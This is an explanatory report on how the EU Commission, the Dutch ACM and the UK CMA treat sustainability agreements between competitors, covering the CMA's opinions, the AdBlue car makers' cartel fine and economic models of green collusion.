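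The Commission gave its first opinion under this procedure in 2025, to wine producers in the French region of Occitanie. Their wine is either organic or certified as Haute Valeur Environnementale, a French environmental label. Producers of these wines tend to earn less than conventional producers. There is too much wine on the market, inflation has made shoppers more sensitive to price, and few shoppers know what sustainable production costs. The producers might therefore stop making wine sustainably.

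The wine producers and their buyers plan to set indicative prices for bulk wine once a year for two years, for each standard and for six grape varieties. The prices will cover the cost of production under each standard, plus a profit margin of up to 20% of that cost. The Commission found that the plan complied with the farming rule.

In most other industries, a joint price with a built-in profit margin would be a restriction by object. The wine agreement may also be weak in practice, because there is already too much wine for sale and higher prices could lead buyers to switch to conventional wine. An indicative price at least allows individual deals.

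The farming rule could also have changed the outcome for the Chicken of Tomorrow. Poultry farmers were parties to that agreement, and the rule covers animal welfare standards. If the new standard was stricter than the law, the farmers and supermarkets would not have had to show that shoppers valued it at €1.46 a kilogram. They would still have had to prove that the agreement was indispensable, which the ACM doubted.

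## The UK Green Agreements Guidance and its assurance against fines

The CMA published its Green Agreements Guidance on 12 October 2023, just under three months after the Commission's guidelines appeared in the Official Journal. The guidance covers fewer aims than the Commission's chapter on sustainability but lets companies count more benefits if their agreement helps combat climate change. The CMA also gives companies that consult it a firmer promise about fines than the Commission does. The official page for the guidance, the CMA's *Environmental sustainability agreements* (2023), lists no revision since.

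### Environmental aims only

The guidance covers agreements between competitors that have an environmental aim, such as cutting emissions or improving water quality, but not those with social aims. When the Fairtrade Foundation asked for an opinion, the CMA (2023) declined to consider the plan's non-environmental benefits to farmers. The guidance would therefore not cover the Commission's example of clothing brands that insist on a minimum wage in their suppliers' factories. Such an agreement could still be lawful in Britain, but the brands would have to assess it under the general competition rules.

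Some agreements also fall under the CMA's general guidance on cooperation between competitors, for instance because they involve joint research. Cleary Gottlieb's *UK CMA Publishes Green Agreements Guidance* explains that companies may then rely on whichever guidance is more favourable, as they can in the EU. The draft guidance would have required them to use the guidance that matched the agreement's "centre of gravity".

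### Agreements unlikely to break the law

Like the Commission, the CMA sees little risk in agreements about companies' internal conduct, in joint awareness campaigns, or in sharing information about how green suppliers are. Its summary of the guidance also lists non-binding industry-wide targets and help for companies in monitoring and reporting on their own targets. The CMA's later opinions show that three other items on the list are narrower than they look in the summary.

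**Small market share.** The summary refers to agreements that "cover less than 10% of the market". In an opinion on a scheme for funding greener farming, the CMA (2026) explained that competitors' combined share must not exceed 10% of any market the agreement affects. So three supermarkets that together hold half the grocery market could not use this rule for a small trial with organic carrots.

The rule for projects nobody could carry out alone applies only if each company lacks the resources or capabilities to do the project individually and there is no less restrictive way to cooperate.

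**Phasing out unsustainable products.** In its opinion on a plan by WWF-UK, the British arm of the conservation group WWF, the CMA (2024) noted that an agreement to phase out unsustainable products is unlikely to raise concerns only if it does not appreciably raise prices or reduce quality or choice. It also must not aim to share out markets or to eliminate or harm competitors. The detergent makers want to phase out a pollutant, but a price increase of about 5% is probably appreciable, so they need an exemption.

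The UK's ordinary exemption test is the same as the EU's. Normally, only benefits to buyers in the affected market count towards the fair share condition, and they must at least equal the harm to those buyers.

### The special test for climate change agreements

The CMA makes one exception, for agreements that contribute to combating climate change. For these, it counts the climate benefits to all UK consumers, whether or not they buy the product. Ashurst's *New UK Green Agreements Guidance published* points out that the final definition of these agreements dropped the draft's reference to the UK's binding climate targets.

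The CMA justifies the exception by the scale of the threat and of public concern about it. In its WWF-UK opinion, it added that lower emissions reduce the costs that climate change would impose on consumers, for example through food prices. It has not extended the exception to other environmental problems, such as biodiversity loss. It probably also helps that the UK government publishes a value for a tonne of carbon dioxide, while there is no agreed value for the loss of a species.

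A British version of the detergent example shows how much the exception matters. The four makers are now in Britain, and making the old ingredient releases a lot of carbon dioxide but does not pollute rivers. The substitute adds 20p to a £4 bottle, and the makers sell 38 million bottles a year, so buyers pay £7.6 million more a year. The switch avoids 55,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and 30% of UK consumers buy the four brands. The example assumes that everyone in the UK benefits equally and that buyers gain nothing else from the switch. The table uses the Treasury's carbon values for 2030, which the CMA considered reasonable to use in the WWF-UK case. The other figures are invented.

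| Value per tonne | Benefit to all UK consumers | Buyers' 30% share | Extra cost to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: £147 | £8.1 million | £2.4 million | £7.6 million |
| Central: £294 | £16.2 million | £4.9 million | £7.6 million |
| High: £442 | £24.3 million | £7.3 million | £7.6 million |

At all three values, the agreement passes the climate test but fails the ordinary test, because the buyers' share is below £7.6 million. At the central value, it would pass the ordinary test only if buyers made up at least 47% of UK consumers.

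The calculation credits the UK with the full value of each tonne, even though everyone in the world benefits from lower emissions and the UK has less than 1% of the world's population. This makes sense because the Treasury's values are "target consistent", meaning they reflect the cost of cutting emissions enough to meet the UK's targets. If the detergent makers avoid a tonne, somebody else in the UK does not have to pay to avoid it. The ACM reasoned in the same way about nitrogen oxides in the coal case. The argument is weaker for emissions abroad, which do not count towards the UK's domestic targets.

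### How mixed agreements are split

Many plans reduce both carbon emissions and other environmental harm. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *A "green" light or a cautious approach* notes that the draft guidance left the line between climate agreements and other environmental agreements slightly blurred, and that the CMA responded by adding a third category, the mixed agreement. The CMA counts the climate benefits of a mixed agreement for all UK consumers, but the other environmental benefits only for buyers.

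Suppose, as in the original example, that the old ingredient pollutes rivers and that cleaner rivers are worth £20 million a year, of which buyers receive £5 million. Dropping the ingredient also avoids 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, worth £2.94 million at the central value. The makers can count the buyers' £5 million and all of the carbon savings, a total of £7.94 million, which is just enough to cover the extra cost of £7.6 million. Without the carbon savings they would be £2.6 million short. They cannot count the other £15 million of benefit from cleaner rivers.

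Companies therefore have good reason to look for carbon savings in a plan whose main purpose is something else.

### Using the open-door policy

Companies are supposed to assess their plan against the guidance first, and then approach the CMA early, before they make the agreement. They can email the CMA to ask for an initial conversation. The CMA may also comment on a draft request if that would save time later.

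A request normally comes from the parties to the agreement. According to the CMA's submission guide, a trade association or non-governmental organisation that applies should be acting on the parties' behalf. Companies do not have to use the guide, which the CMA published in April 2024, but it shows what officials want to know:

- **The plan:** who will take part, what exactly they will agree, when it starts and how long it lasts.
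- **The market:** how companies set prices, what matters to customers, and rough market shares.
- **The environmental problem:** what would happen without the agreement, and why earlier efforts by companies alone or together were not enough.
- **The harm:** how far prices might rise or quality fall, and which businesses might lose out.
- **The exemption conditions**, if the agreement could restrict competition: what the benefits are, who receives them, which alternatives the companies considered, and how much competition would remain.
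- **Other authorities:** whether the companies have asked another competition authority for advice, and whether related agreements are under investigation or before a court.

Applicants should also say which points the guidance leaves unclear. The CMA does not promise to accept every request. In what it calls a "light touch" review, it relies on public information and what the applicants submit, and does not check their statements with customers, suppliers or competitors.

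Even a light review can take almost a year. WWF-UK applied on 29 March 2023, when the guidance was still a draft. The CMA sent two sets of written questions, held three calls and asked more questions by email. WWF-UK took until 10 August to answer the second set. The opinion is dated 19 March 2024. The CMA sets no deadline in the guidance and warns that it may be unable to meet the applicants' timetable.

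The CMA discusses an opinion with the applicants before publishing it and lets them comment on what should stay confidential. The published Fairtrade opinion, for example, leaves out the retailers' names.

### What the CMA promises

The CMA does not expect to take enforcement action against agreements that clearly correspond to the principles of its guidance, even if the companies have not consulted it. It tells companies that do consult it the same thing, provided it raises no concerns about their plan or they resolve the ones it raises. These statements are forecasts, and the CMA can change its view.

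The assurance against fines is firmer, but only companies that use the open-door policy get it. In both the Fairtrade and WWF-UK opinions, the CMA said it "would not issue fines" if it later re-examined the agreement and found it unlawful. This covers the retailers that carry out the agreement as well as the applicant, while the Commission's promise covers only applicants. The British version therefore suits a trade association or charity that applies for a whole group.

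Different events affect the two promises differently:

| Event | CMA expects no enforcement | CMA will not fine |
|---|---|---|
| The CMA reconsiders although nothing has changed | No longer applies | Still applies |
| The parties withheld information that would have made a material difference | Void | Void |
| The Fairtrade scheme grows to cover a material part of the market | No longer applies until the plan is reassessed | The opinion does not say |
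| Circumstances change and the parties to the WWF-UK plan do not make the adjustments needed | No longer applies | The CMA may withdraw the promise for later conduct |

Under the submission guide, applicants lose their protection if they withhold information that "could be relevant", but under the opinions they lose it only if the information would have made a material difference. The opinions are probably a better indication of what the CMA would do, though a careful applicant would follow the guide's stricter rule.

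The CMA does not list honest mistakes among the things that void the promises. If the detergent makers predicted in good faith that prices would rise by 20p, but prices rose by 50p, they would have to reassess the agreement and might have to change it. The WWF-UK opinion suggests that they would not face fines for the time before they learned of the problem. In the EU, the Commission's letter would stop applying because its facts were wrong.

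Companies also have to keep their agreement under review after receiving an opinion. An opinion does not cover the period before it was issued. In its 2026 opinion, the CMA wrote that its guidance takes effect on the day of issue, although the scheme had already been running for almost a year.

Slaughter and May's *The CMA issues informal guidance on WWF-UK's proposal for grocery retailers* warns that the CMA's protection does not rule out fines from elsewhere. The protection also does not stop people who say the agreement harmed them from claiming damages.

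### Fairtrade bananas, coffee and cocoa

The CMA published its first opinion on 14 December 2023. The Fairtrade Foundation, which licenses the Fairtrade label in the UK, wanted grocery retailers to buy extra Fairtrade bananas, coffee or cocoa from a selected pool of producers for three to five years. A guaranteed buyer would make it easier for farmers to invest in planting trees, using less synthetic fertiliser or growing a wider range of crops.

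Each retailer would choose which of the three products to include and commit to a minimum quantity. The figures under discussion were about 1,500 tonnes of cocoa a year, at least 400 tonnes of coffee, and one or two banana products or at least 5,000 tonnes of bananas. Retailers would pay at least Fairtrade's minimum price, plus its premium, which goes into a fund that farmers and workers control.

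The CMA looked for effects on competition between the retailers and between the producers. Retailers that publicly promise to buy certain products reveal some of their future plans. The CMA thought this did little to reduce the retailers' uncertainty about each other's plans, because they would not tell each other how much they meant to buy above the minimum. Third parties would collect any data that Fairtrade needed to run the scheme. Each retailer would set its own shop prices and decide how to use the extra supply, for example by launching a new Fairtrade coffee or mixing the beans into a coffee without the label.

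Producers outside the pool risked losing sales. Fairtrade expected to select only 2 to 3% of its banana, coffee and cocoa producers, on objective and non-discriminatory terms. The scheme would cover less than 5% of UK coffee imports, less than 10% of cocoa imports and less than 15% of banana imports, so the remaining producers could still compete for most of the market.

The CMA concluded that the scheme was unlikely to raise competition concerns, so it did not need to apply the exemption conditions. To the extent that the promises on volume and duration limited the retailers' freedom, the CMA considered them necessary for the scheme and proportionate to its aim.

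The CMA did not assess the term closest to price fixing, which was that all the participating retailers would pay at least the same minimum price. It treated the minimum price as part of the existing Fairtrade system, which it said it had not prioritised assessing. This is understandable, because the minimum price was not new and market prices are often higher. But another industry could not rely on the opinion to introduce a minimum price of its own.

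### Supermarkets and their suppliers' climate targets

WWF-UK's plan could affect competition more. In November 2022 five supermarkets had promised to get suppliers responsible for at least half of their supply chain emissions to set net zero targets in line with 1.5°C of warming. WWF-UK wanted to raise that share of emissions to 80%. Supermarkets would reward suppliers that set targets on time, for example with better payment terms, and penalise those that did not, for example by delisting them (no longer selling their products). The participating supermarkets sold about 60% of UK groceries.

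The CMA did not consider this a restriction by object. Each supermarket would still decide its own shop prices and quality, so the CMA also saw little risk to competition between them. It was more concerned about the suppliers. The agreement only required them to set targets, but the CMA reasonably assumed that most would try to meet them, which accounts for most of the cost. Suppliers could pass higher costs on to shoppers. Some might leave the market, which would do the most harm where only a few companies make a product.

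Several features of the plan reduced these risks:

- Each supermarket would choose which suppliers to include and decide on its own rewards and penalties.
- Suppliers responsible for up to 20% of a supermarket's emissions could stay outside, which leaves room for those that are not ready.
- Small companies could use a cheaper procedure to set targets.
- An existing code of practice limits how supermarkets may delist suppliers. The official who enforces it told the CMA that a supplier's investment in meeting the targets would affect how much notice a supermarket has to give.

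The CMA also relied on the supermarkets' interest in having several suppliers. This is sensible, but a supermarket that has publicly promised to reach 80% may not be entirely free to make an exception for a struggling supplier with high emissions.

Because the suppliers were not yet known, the CMA could not rule out some harm. It therefore went through the exemption conditions, starting with an estimate of what the lower emissions would be worth:

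| | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra annual cut if all retailers moved from 50% to 80% | 12 million tonnes | 25 to 26 million tonnes |
| Reduced to the participants' 60% market share | about 7 million tonnes | about 15 million tonnes |
| Central value per tonne | £294 | £398 |
| Central estimate of annual benefit | £2.2 billion | £6.1 billion |
| Range | £1.1 to £3.3 billion | £3.0 to £9.1 billion |

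The CMA warned that the actual benefits were likely to be lower than estimated. Some suppliers would cut emissions without the agreement, others would miss their targets, and the figures are not discounted even though most of the benefits come much later. The benefits could also be higher if suppliers apply their new methods to everything they sell, including goods for supermarkets outside the agreement.

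There is no matching estimate of the harm, but the CMA judged that the risk of significant harm was low and concluded that the benefits would probably equal or exceed the harm. The opinion cites a 2020 report for the Climate Change Committee, which advises the government, that put the net private cost of moving British farming and land use to net zero at £0.7 billion a year. Even if the supermarkets' plan caused all of that cost, it would be below the lowest estimate of benefits in 2030. This is only a rough comparison, because the figure leaves out most of the cost to food manufacturers.

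The CMA applied the climate test here, but the plan could probably have passed the ordinary test too. Nearly everyone in the UK buys groceries, and the participants sell well over half of them, so the people who might pay more are mostly the people who benefit. An agreement like the detergent makers', in which a minority of consumers pay for a benefit to everyone, would be a much better test of the exception.

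On indispensability, the CMA accepted that suppliers face unnecessary costs when several supermarkets make different demands, and that the supermarkets' separate efforts had produced mixed results. It also agreed that the supermarkets did not need to decide together which suppliers to include or how to reward those suppliers. This suggests that other applicants should agree on no more than their goal requires.

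The CMA did not expect to take enforcement action. But it had not consulted any suppliers, so it told the supermarkets to take account of suppliers' feedback and to return to the CMA if they saw credible evidence of serious harm. For example, the supermarkets should consider removing a product from the agreement if its suppliers faced disproportionate costs.

The plan may not have gone ahead in this form. According to the CMA's *Informal guidance on WWF's proposal* (2024), WWF-UK told the CMA before the opinion came out that parts of the plan might change, or that other initiatives might replace it, for reasons unrelated to the opinion.

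### A recommended provider for builders' merchants

In the next opinion, the risk fell on companies that sell a service to the industry. The Builders Merchants Federation is a trade association with 1,020 member companies. Its merchants were under pressure to show how responsibly their suppliers operate, but only about 20 merchants properly checked them. The federation wanted to develop a standard questionnaire for suppliers and recommend one company, Verisio, to assess the answers. Suppliers would fill in one form instead of a different one for every customer. Each merchant would still decide which suppliers to use.

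The CMA (2025) feared that the recommendation would work much like an order. If most merchants followed it, at least nine other companies that could do the checks might lose any chance of winning the industry's business, and Verisio could then raise its prices or let its service get worse. Verisio's position would also keep getting stronger, because the more merchants used its platform, the more suppliers would have to join it, and the more suppliers joined, the more merchants would have to use it.

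The federation first applied in February 2024. After discussions with the CMA, it changed the plan in four ways:

- It will hold a competition for the recommendation within two years of the launch, and repeat this regularly.
- Any rival provider can use the questionnaire.
- Suppliers and merchants can transfer completed assessments to another provider at no extra cost.
- Merchants can do the same with the data about their supply chains.

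The CMA also wanted the federation to share the method for turning answers into risk ratings, since the questions alone would be of little use to a rival. It made equal treatment of non-members a condition of its opinion. With these changes, it considered the risk of significant harm low and thought an exemption plausible if some harm remained. In March 2025 it concluded that it would not expect to take action.

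This is the clearest case of the CMA improving a plan before it started. The original version might well have been unlawful, and a company that lost business because of it would have had little way of knowing about the discussions.

### Guide prices for greener farming

The fourth opinion, dated 21 January 2026, concerns Landscape Enterprise Networks, a scheme run by the consultancy 3Keel in which food companies, water companies, councils and others jointly pay farmers to look after soil, rivers and wildlife. Over 350 farmers have received more than £21 million through its trials since 2021. The CMA classified the scheme as a mixed agreement because it cuts emissions and also has other environmental benefits.

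The CMA assessed only the general framework. It found the rules on who may join plausible, as long as 3Keel applies them fairly and does not unreasonably exclude smaller businesses. The scheme works through joint buying by the funders and joint selling by the farmers, but the CMA left companies to assess those deals themselves. The outcome of each assessment depends on which competitors take part in the project and how large they are.

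The most interesting issue is that 3Keel tells farmers roughly what to charge for some measures, such as planting a cover crop to protect the soil in winter. Many farmers have never sold such a service before, and some had asked for less than they needed to do the work. If the farmers agreed among themselves to use these guide prices, that would probably be a restriction by object. The CMA found no sign of such an agreement, but guide prices can have a similar effect without one. Suppose the guide price is £100 and a farmer could do the work for £80. The farmer knows the neighbours have seen the same figure, and may expect them to ask for £100 too.

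This is less likely because farmers are free to ask for more or less, trading takes place only once a year, and the group of farmers can change. The risk is greater where 3Keel has a strong position in a region or the farmers have similar costs. 3Keel also told the CMA that it wanted to bring "some commonality" to farmers' pricing, which the CMA said would increase the risk.

According to the CMA's *Informal guidance on the Landscape Enterprise Networks scheme*, guide prices could still be lawful if the projects would be impossible without them, or if the prices met the exemption conditions. The CMA did not have enough information to say whether the projects needed guide prices, but it did not expect to take action against the framework, subject to conditions.

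*Narrowing the LENs*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, called the opinion a missed opportunity that did not give the businesses the reassurance they needed. The firm had already written after the builders' merchants case that companies might feel they were "still waiting for guidance that truly moves the dial". The complaint is fair about the joint deals, which are what the scheme consists of in practice. But 3Keel had asked about a framework for future projects whose members and market shares nobody knew yet, so the CMA could hardly have cleared them all in advance.

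## The car makers fined over emissions cleaning, and the economic case against green agreements

In July 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over an agreement that made an industry less green. Together with Daimler, then the maker of Mercedes cars, they had told each other that their diesel cars would not clean exhaust gas better than the law required. Some economists think that competitors who agree on how green to be will often end up less green than if they had decided separately, even if they mean well.

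### Small tanks for AdBlue

Diesel engines emit nitrogen oxides. Car makers can remove most of them by injecting AdBlue, a solution of urea in water, into the exhaust from a separate tank. Injecting more can make the exhaust cleaner, but then the driver has to refill sooner or the car needs a bigger tank, which adds weight and takes up space in the boot.

On 25 June 2009 the companies agreed to use small AdBlue tanks in Europe that would last 10,000 km between refills. They assumed that a car would use 0.8 to 1.0 litres per 1,000 km, so most makers would need tanks of 8 to 10 litres. The European Commission's official summary of the decision, *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021, in Polish), adds that they exchanged details about individual models. They knew that using more AdBlue would clean exhaust better than the law required in some driving conditions, and they signalled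 to each other that they would not aim for this. The infringement ended on 1 October 2014, when they accepted that they could not agree on a uniform tank size.

Daimler reported the contacts in December 2015 and paid no fine, which saved it about €727 million. Volkswagen applied for leniency seven months later, received a 45% reduction and paid €502 million. BMW did not apply for leniency and paid €373 million.

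The Commission took 16% of each company's 2013 sales of new diesel cars with this technology, multiplied that by the 5.27 years of the infringement, and added another 16% of those sales as a deterrent. This comes to almost exactly one year's sales. The Commission then gave all the companies 20% off because the type of case was new, and 10% for settling. BMW's fine therefore implies sales of about €516 million.

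### Why holding back a technology is a restriction by object

The companies had coordinated only on technical matters, not on prices or quantities. Article 101 lists limits on technical development alongside price fixing, but the Commission had never before based a cartel decision on such limits alone, according to IAAF's *European Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition* (2021), a reprint of the press release. The Commission treated the conduct as a restriction by object, so the decision also matters for agreements to slow AI development.

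The reasoning is similar to that for price fixing. A car maker deciding on a tank has to consider that a rival might launch a cleaner model and win its customers. Once it knows that its rivals will do no more than the law requires, that risk disappears, and it has less reason to do more itself.

The companies objected that they had never carried out the plan. Volkswagen said its tanks and ranges were two to three times larger than those discussed (quoted in WhichCar). BMW's spokesman Rebstock wrote in *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* that BMW had fitted most of its cars with two tanks. He said the talks were meant to persuade the oil industry to build a network of refill points, and that the car makers had openly told the oil companies and two trade associations about the talks.

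The Commission accepted that the real tanks were much larger, but this did not help the companies. Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted legal territory* explains that an agreement can be an infringement by object even if nobody implements it. Being open did not protect them either, so companies should not assume that announcing a green agreement will.

The Commission acknowledged that even this agreement had an environmental argument in its favour, because smaller tanks make a car lighter and so reduce its fuel use and carbon dioxide emissions. But the decision, as quoted in the law firm Schoenherr's *Green Antitrust* (2021), requires claimed benefits to be "solely caused by" the agreement and significant enough to cast doubt on whether it is harmful by its nature. Any of the companies could have fitted a small tank on its own to save weight.

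### What the engineers could still discuss

On the day of the decision, the Commission's competition department sent the companies a letter (European Commission, *Case AT.40178*, 2021) saying that it saw no reason to further investigate eight other kinds of cooperation from the same talks.

| Cooperation | The department's main reason |
|---|---|
| A standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks | Drivers can use any bottle or pump |
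| Quality standards for AdBlue | Producers can make one fluid for all these cars |
| Joint specifications for parts | They set a minimum, and each maker can demand more |
| A shared software platform for dosing | Each maker sets the dose for its own models |
| Joint development of systems that use liquid | Each maker can still develop other technologies |
| Similar warnings when AdBlue runs low | Drivers are unlikely to choose a car for its warnings |
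| Planning refill points | Drivers need them, and the makers share only anonymous, combined data |
| A common position on future laws | It serves only to influence legislation |

This is close to informal guidance that nobody had requested. Margrethe Vestager, the competition commissioner, said it would also guide companies outside the cartel, according to MLex.

The companies could therefore standardise the opening of the tank but not coordinate its size. As far as the department could see, none of the eight arrangements limited how well a car cleaned its exhaust. Vestager said the case was about "how legitimate technical cooperation went wrong". That could easily happen, because to plan refill points the engineers needed an estimate of total demand for AdBlue, which depends on how much each car uses. A third party could have combined the makers' figures, as in several of the agreements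 that the ACM and the CMA later cleared.

### Who paid for the smaller tanks

*Colluding against Environmental Regulation* (Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues, 2024), published in the Review of Economic Studies in 2026, estimates the damage. It combines data on European car sales from 2007 to 2018 with tank sizes and on-road emissions tests. The average tank held 16 litres, and the paper calculates that it needed another 13 to meet the legal emissions limit. More than 70% of the diesel vehicles exceeded the limit, and average emissions were three times the limit.

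They conclude that the cartel contributed to car makers missing the standard, as well as stopping them from beating it. In one of their scenarios, all the makers would have complied if each had decided alone. In another, the industry would still have fallen short without the cartel, but by less.

Breaking the rules together also reduced the three groups' expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million, depending on the scenario. A small tank looks less suspicious if rivals have small tanks too, rivals that are also breaking the rules are less likely to report a company, and a company's reputation suffers less when others are caught with it.

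The researchers estimate that the cartel made society worse off by between €1.57 billion and €5.57 billion. They put the fine at €2.7 billion and consider it enough to make up for the harm. But the companies had to pay €875 million, which is less than the lowest estimate of the harm.

Car buyers gained from the cartel because they got larger boots and the cars cost less to make. A buyer would pay an estimated €231 to avoid losing the boot space that a large enough tank takes up. An authority that counted only the effects on buyers could therefore have found the agreement beneficial, even though everyone else breathed dirtier air. Counting the effects on the whole of society would include this harm, although people who argue for that approach usually have helpful agreements in mind.

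The study also calls into question the Commission's assumption that the companies would otherwise have competed to clean emissions better than the law required. In the study's model, no car maker does this, because cleaning costs money and takes up boot space, and buyers pay nothing extra for it. If the model is right, there was little such competition to restrict, and most of the harm came from cars that did not meet the legal standard.

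### A model in which agreements reduce sustainability

Much of the economic argument about green agreements depends on whether buyers pay for the green quality. Schinkel and Spiegel (2017), in *Can collusion promote sustainable consumption and production?*, assume that they do. In their model, two firms sell similar products. Each firm first chooses how sustainable to make its product and then how much to produce. The price that firm 1 can charge is

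p₁ = a + v₁ − q₁ − γq₂

Here v₁ is the sustainability of its product, q₁ and q₂ are the two firms' outputs, and a is the strength of demand. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the more alike the products are. Each extra unit of sustainability raises the price buyers will pay by one unit. Providing sustainability v₁ costs the firm rv₁²/2 in total, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

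If A is a minus the cost of making one unit, the firms choose these levels of sustainability:

- Competing: v = 4A ÷ (r(2 − γ)(2 + γ)² − 4)
- Agreeing on sustainability but competing on output: v = 2A ÷ (r(2 + γ)² − 2)

The table shows the results for the invented values A = 100, γ = 0.5 and r = 2. It also includes the two cases in which the firms agree on output. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid.

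| What the firms agree on | Sustainability | Output per firm | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.1 | 50.8 | 3,878 |
| Sustainability only | 19.0 | 47.6 | 3,401 |
| Output only | 33.3 | 44.4 | 2,963 |
| Both | 20.0 | 40.0 | 2,400 |

Firms supply the least sustainability when they agree on how much to supply. When one firm improves its product by one unit, it sells 0.53 units more and its rival sells 0.13 units fewer. A competing firm ignores its rival's lost sales, but firms that decide together subtract them, so the improvement is worth only 0.40 units of sales to them and they stop improving sooner. In the example, they supply 30% less sustainability than competing firms and each earns 3% more profit.

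The firms invest most in sustainability when they agree only on output. They can no longer win customers by producing more, so they compete harder on sustainability. This does not make price cartels a good environmental policy, because buyers gain only if the products are close substitutes (γ above about 0.56) and sustainability is cheap. The extra investment also depends on the firms choosing sustainability before output. In an earlier model by Myles and Hashimzade, where firms choose investment and price at the same time, a cartel invests less.

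Schinkel and Spiegel therefore think authorities have it backwards when they consider agreements on sustainability but reject agreements on prices or output. Requiring full compensation for buyers does not solve the problem. In the example, an agreement on sustainability would have to restore it to 27.1, the level the firms would have supplied without an agreement. An agreement on output would deliver only 25.4, because the firms must produce as much as under competition and can no longer use sustainability to take sales from each other.

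Competing firms also fall short in the model, supplying little more than half of the level of 50 that would be best for buyers and firms together.

The model also assumes that the firms agree on an exact level. Under the Commission's soft safe harbour, they may agree only on a minimum and must remain free to exceed it. In the example, a minimum of 19 would have no effect, because each firm would choose 27.1 anyway. It would do harm if the firms also understood that nobody would go above it, which was the Commission's complaint about AdBlue.

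### Companies that want to do good

*Corporate social responsibility by joint agreement* (2024), by Schinkel and the economist Leonard Treuren, allows for companies that care about more than profit. Its model again has similar products and buyers who pay extra for responsible production, but firms may now also want to behave responsibly. The paper still finds that agreements on the level of responsibility reduce firms' effort compared with competition, and that they weaken both the profit motive for that effort and the wish to behave responsibly.

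As in the 2017 model, only agreements on output increase effort, and these reduce total welfare in the market. Benefits to outsiders might justify an agreement on output, but never one on responsibility itself. A stricter legal standard, with firms still competing, always leaves buyers and firms better off in total. That supports the Dutch government's choice in 2014 to set a minimum efficiency for coal plants by law. But Schinkel and Spiegel acknowledge that governments do not always know enough to set a good standard. Governments may also not want to set one.

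### How a public aim can cover a cartel

In a presentation for competition economists, Schinkel (2023) also warned that the wider the range of benefits an authority counts, the less green agreements become.

Suppose, for example, that the detergent makers mainly want higher prices, and that their agreement costs buyers €7.6 million a year. They will then do only as much for the rivers as the authority demands. If the authority counts only the quarter of the benefits that goes to buyers, cleaner rivers must be worth €30.4 million a year. If it counts all the benefits, €7.6 million is enough, so it gets a quarter of the environmental improvement for the same price increase.

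This is a good reason for caution, but the argument depends on companies being able to reduce the benefit until they only just pass. The detergent makers can only keep the ingredient or drop it. Dropping it is worth €20 million, and the strict test would block an agreement to do so.

A second problem is that buyers differ. Schinkel and Tóth, cited by Schinkel and Spiegel, found that if buyers differ enough, a higher price leaves some of them worse off despite cleaner surroundings, because those who buy the most of the product value the public benefit least.

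### When an agreement can lead to more

Schinkel and Spiegel's result reverses if one firm's effort helps its rival enough. Buyers may hear that the detergent industry is polluting less without knowing which brands have changed, so the polluting brands benefit too. A firm that acts alone then shares the reward with its rivals, so it does too little.

In the model, s measures how much one firm's sustainability raises the price buyers will pay for the other's product, and γ measures how alike the products are. An agreement increases sustainability if s is greater than γ/2, so the spillover has to be larger when the products are more alike. With γ at 0.5, buyers must value the rival's sustainability more than a quarter as much as the firm's own. At exactly a quarter, the rival's gain from the spillover cancels out the sales it loses.

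The Dutch chicken survey offers weak evidence of such an effect, because respondents would pay more for a chicken that many other people also bought. A supermarket that switched to slower-growing chicken may therefore have made it more attractive in other shops too, but the survey did not measure this directly.

The model also leaves out cases in which a green product costs more than buyers will pay. Schinkel and Spiegel note that firms then have no reason to invest. By the ACM's figures, the chicken agreement, one of their main examples, was such a case. The model does not show that an agreement on such a product would reduce sustainability, because firms would not invest in it without an agreement either.

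An agreement can still matter here. A detergent maker loses at least €1.5 million a year if it switches alone, but only €250,000 if all four switch. If a clean reputation, or avoiding a stricter law, is worth €500,000 a year to each maker, none would switch alone, but all four would benefit from switching together.

This also answers part of the case against agreements between well-meaning firms, because Schinkel and Treuren assume that buyers pay extra for responsibility. If buyers pay nothing extra, firms don't compete on responsibility, so an agreement can't weaken that competition.

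Alé-Chilet and colleagues describe a similar market. A car maker that cleans its emissions less takes customers from those that clean more, so every maker would like its rivals to clean more. In such a market, companies could sometimes profit from agreeing to do more. The paper shows that the car makers could profit from agreeing to do less only because this also reduced the penalties they expected. Where regulators enforce the rules well, or companies want to avoid a new law, the same incentives could favour an agreement to clean more.

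### Would the companies do as much without it?

Before clearing an agreement, an authority therefore needs to know whether the companies would do as much, or more, without it. Schinkel asks whether the agreement would change an industry that is stuck, and whether the industry would revert if the agreement ended. If it would not revert, the agreement should be temporary.

| Agreement | What the companies would probably do without it |
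|---|---|
| AdBlue tanks | At least as much, since they had the technology |
| Chicken of Tomorrow | More, judging by what the supermarkets did later |
| Washing machines | Less, because advertising had not changed what people bought |
| Detergent | Less, if the first maker to switch loses three customers in ten |

The chicken entry is uncertain, because the supermarkets may still have been following their shared plan when they switched. The detergent makers could test whether they need an agreement by having one of them sell the cleaner version at €4.20 in a single region for a few months. If it kept nearly all its customers, the makers would not need an agreement. If it lost three in ten, they would have better evidence of the need than a survey, because people would have been spending their own money.

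The makers' own account is weaker evidence, because companies that want to coordinate have an incentive to claim that they could not act alone. The ACM and the CMA base their informal opinions mainly on what applicants tell them. A competitor that already sells a cleaner product, or a supplier whose cleaner ingredient the companies have turned down, would be a better source.

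## How much protection the schemes give and how much they are used

Companies that ask for an opinion describe their plan to an authority that could fine them, and in return they get a promise from that authority alone. The three authorities have published at least 21 opinions on these terms, 15 of them from the ACM.

| | ACM | Commission | CMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals covered | Environmental, social and economic | Any, if the legal question is new | Environmental only |
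| Whose benefits count | Buyers; wider environmental benefits can also persuade the ACM not to act | Buyers | Buyers; all UK consumers for climate benefits |
| Who may ask | Companies and bodies acting for them | Parties to the agreement, or their associations | Businesses, trade associations, NGOs and representatives |
| Publication | Yes, without confidential details | Yes, without confidential details | Yes, without confidential details |
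| Time to an answer in known cases | 2 to 16 months | Under 7 months | 12 to 13 months |
| How long the opinion holds | Until the ACM decides to investigate | While the facts remain as described | Until circumstances or the CMA's view change |
| Fines | None if applicants acted in good faith and adjust the plan | None "in principle" for applicants relying on the letter in good faith | None unless the parties withheld material information |
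| Published opinions | 15, from 2022 to July 2026 | 2, both in 2025 | 4, from December 2023 to January 2026 |

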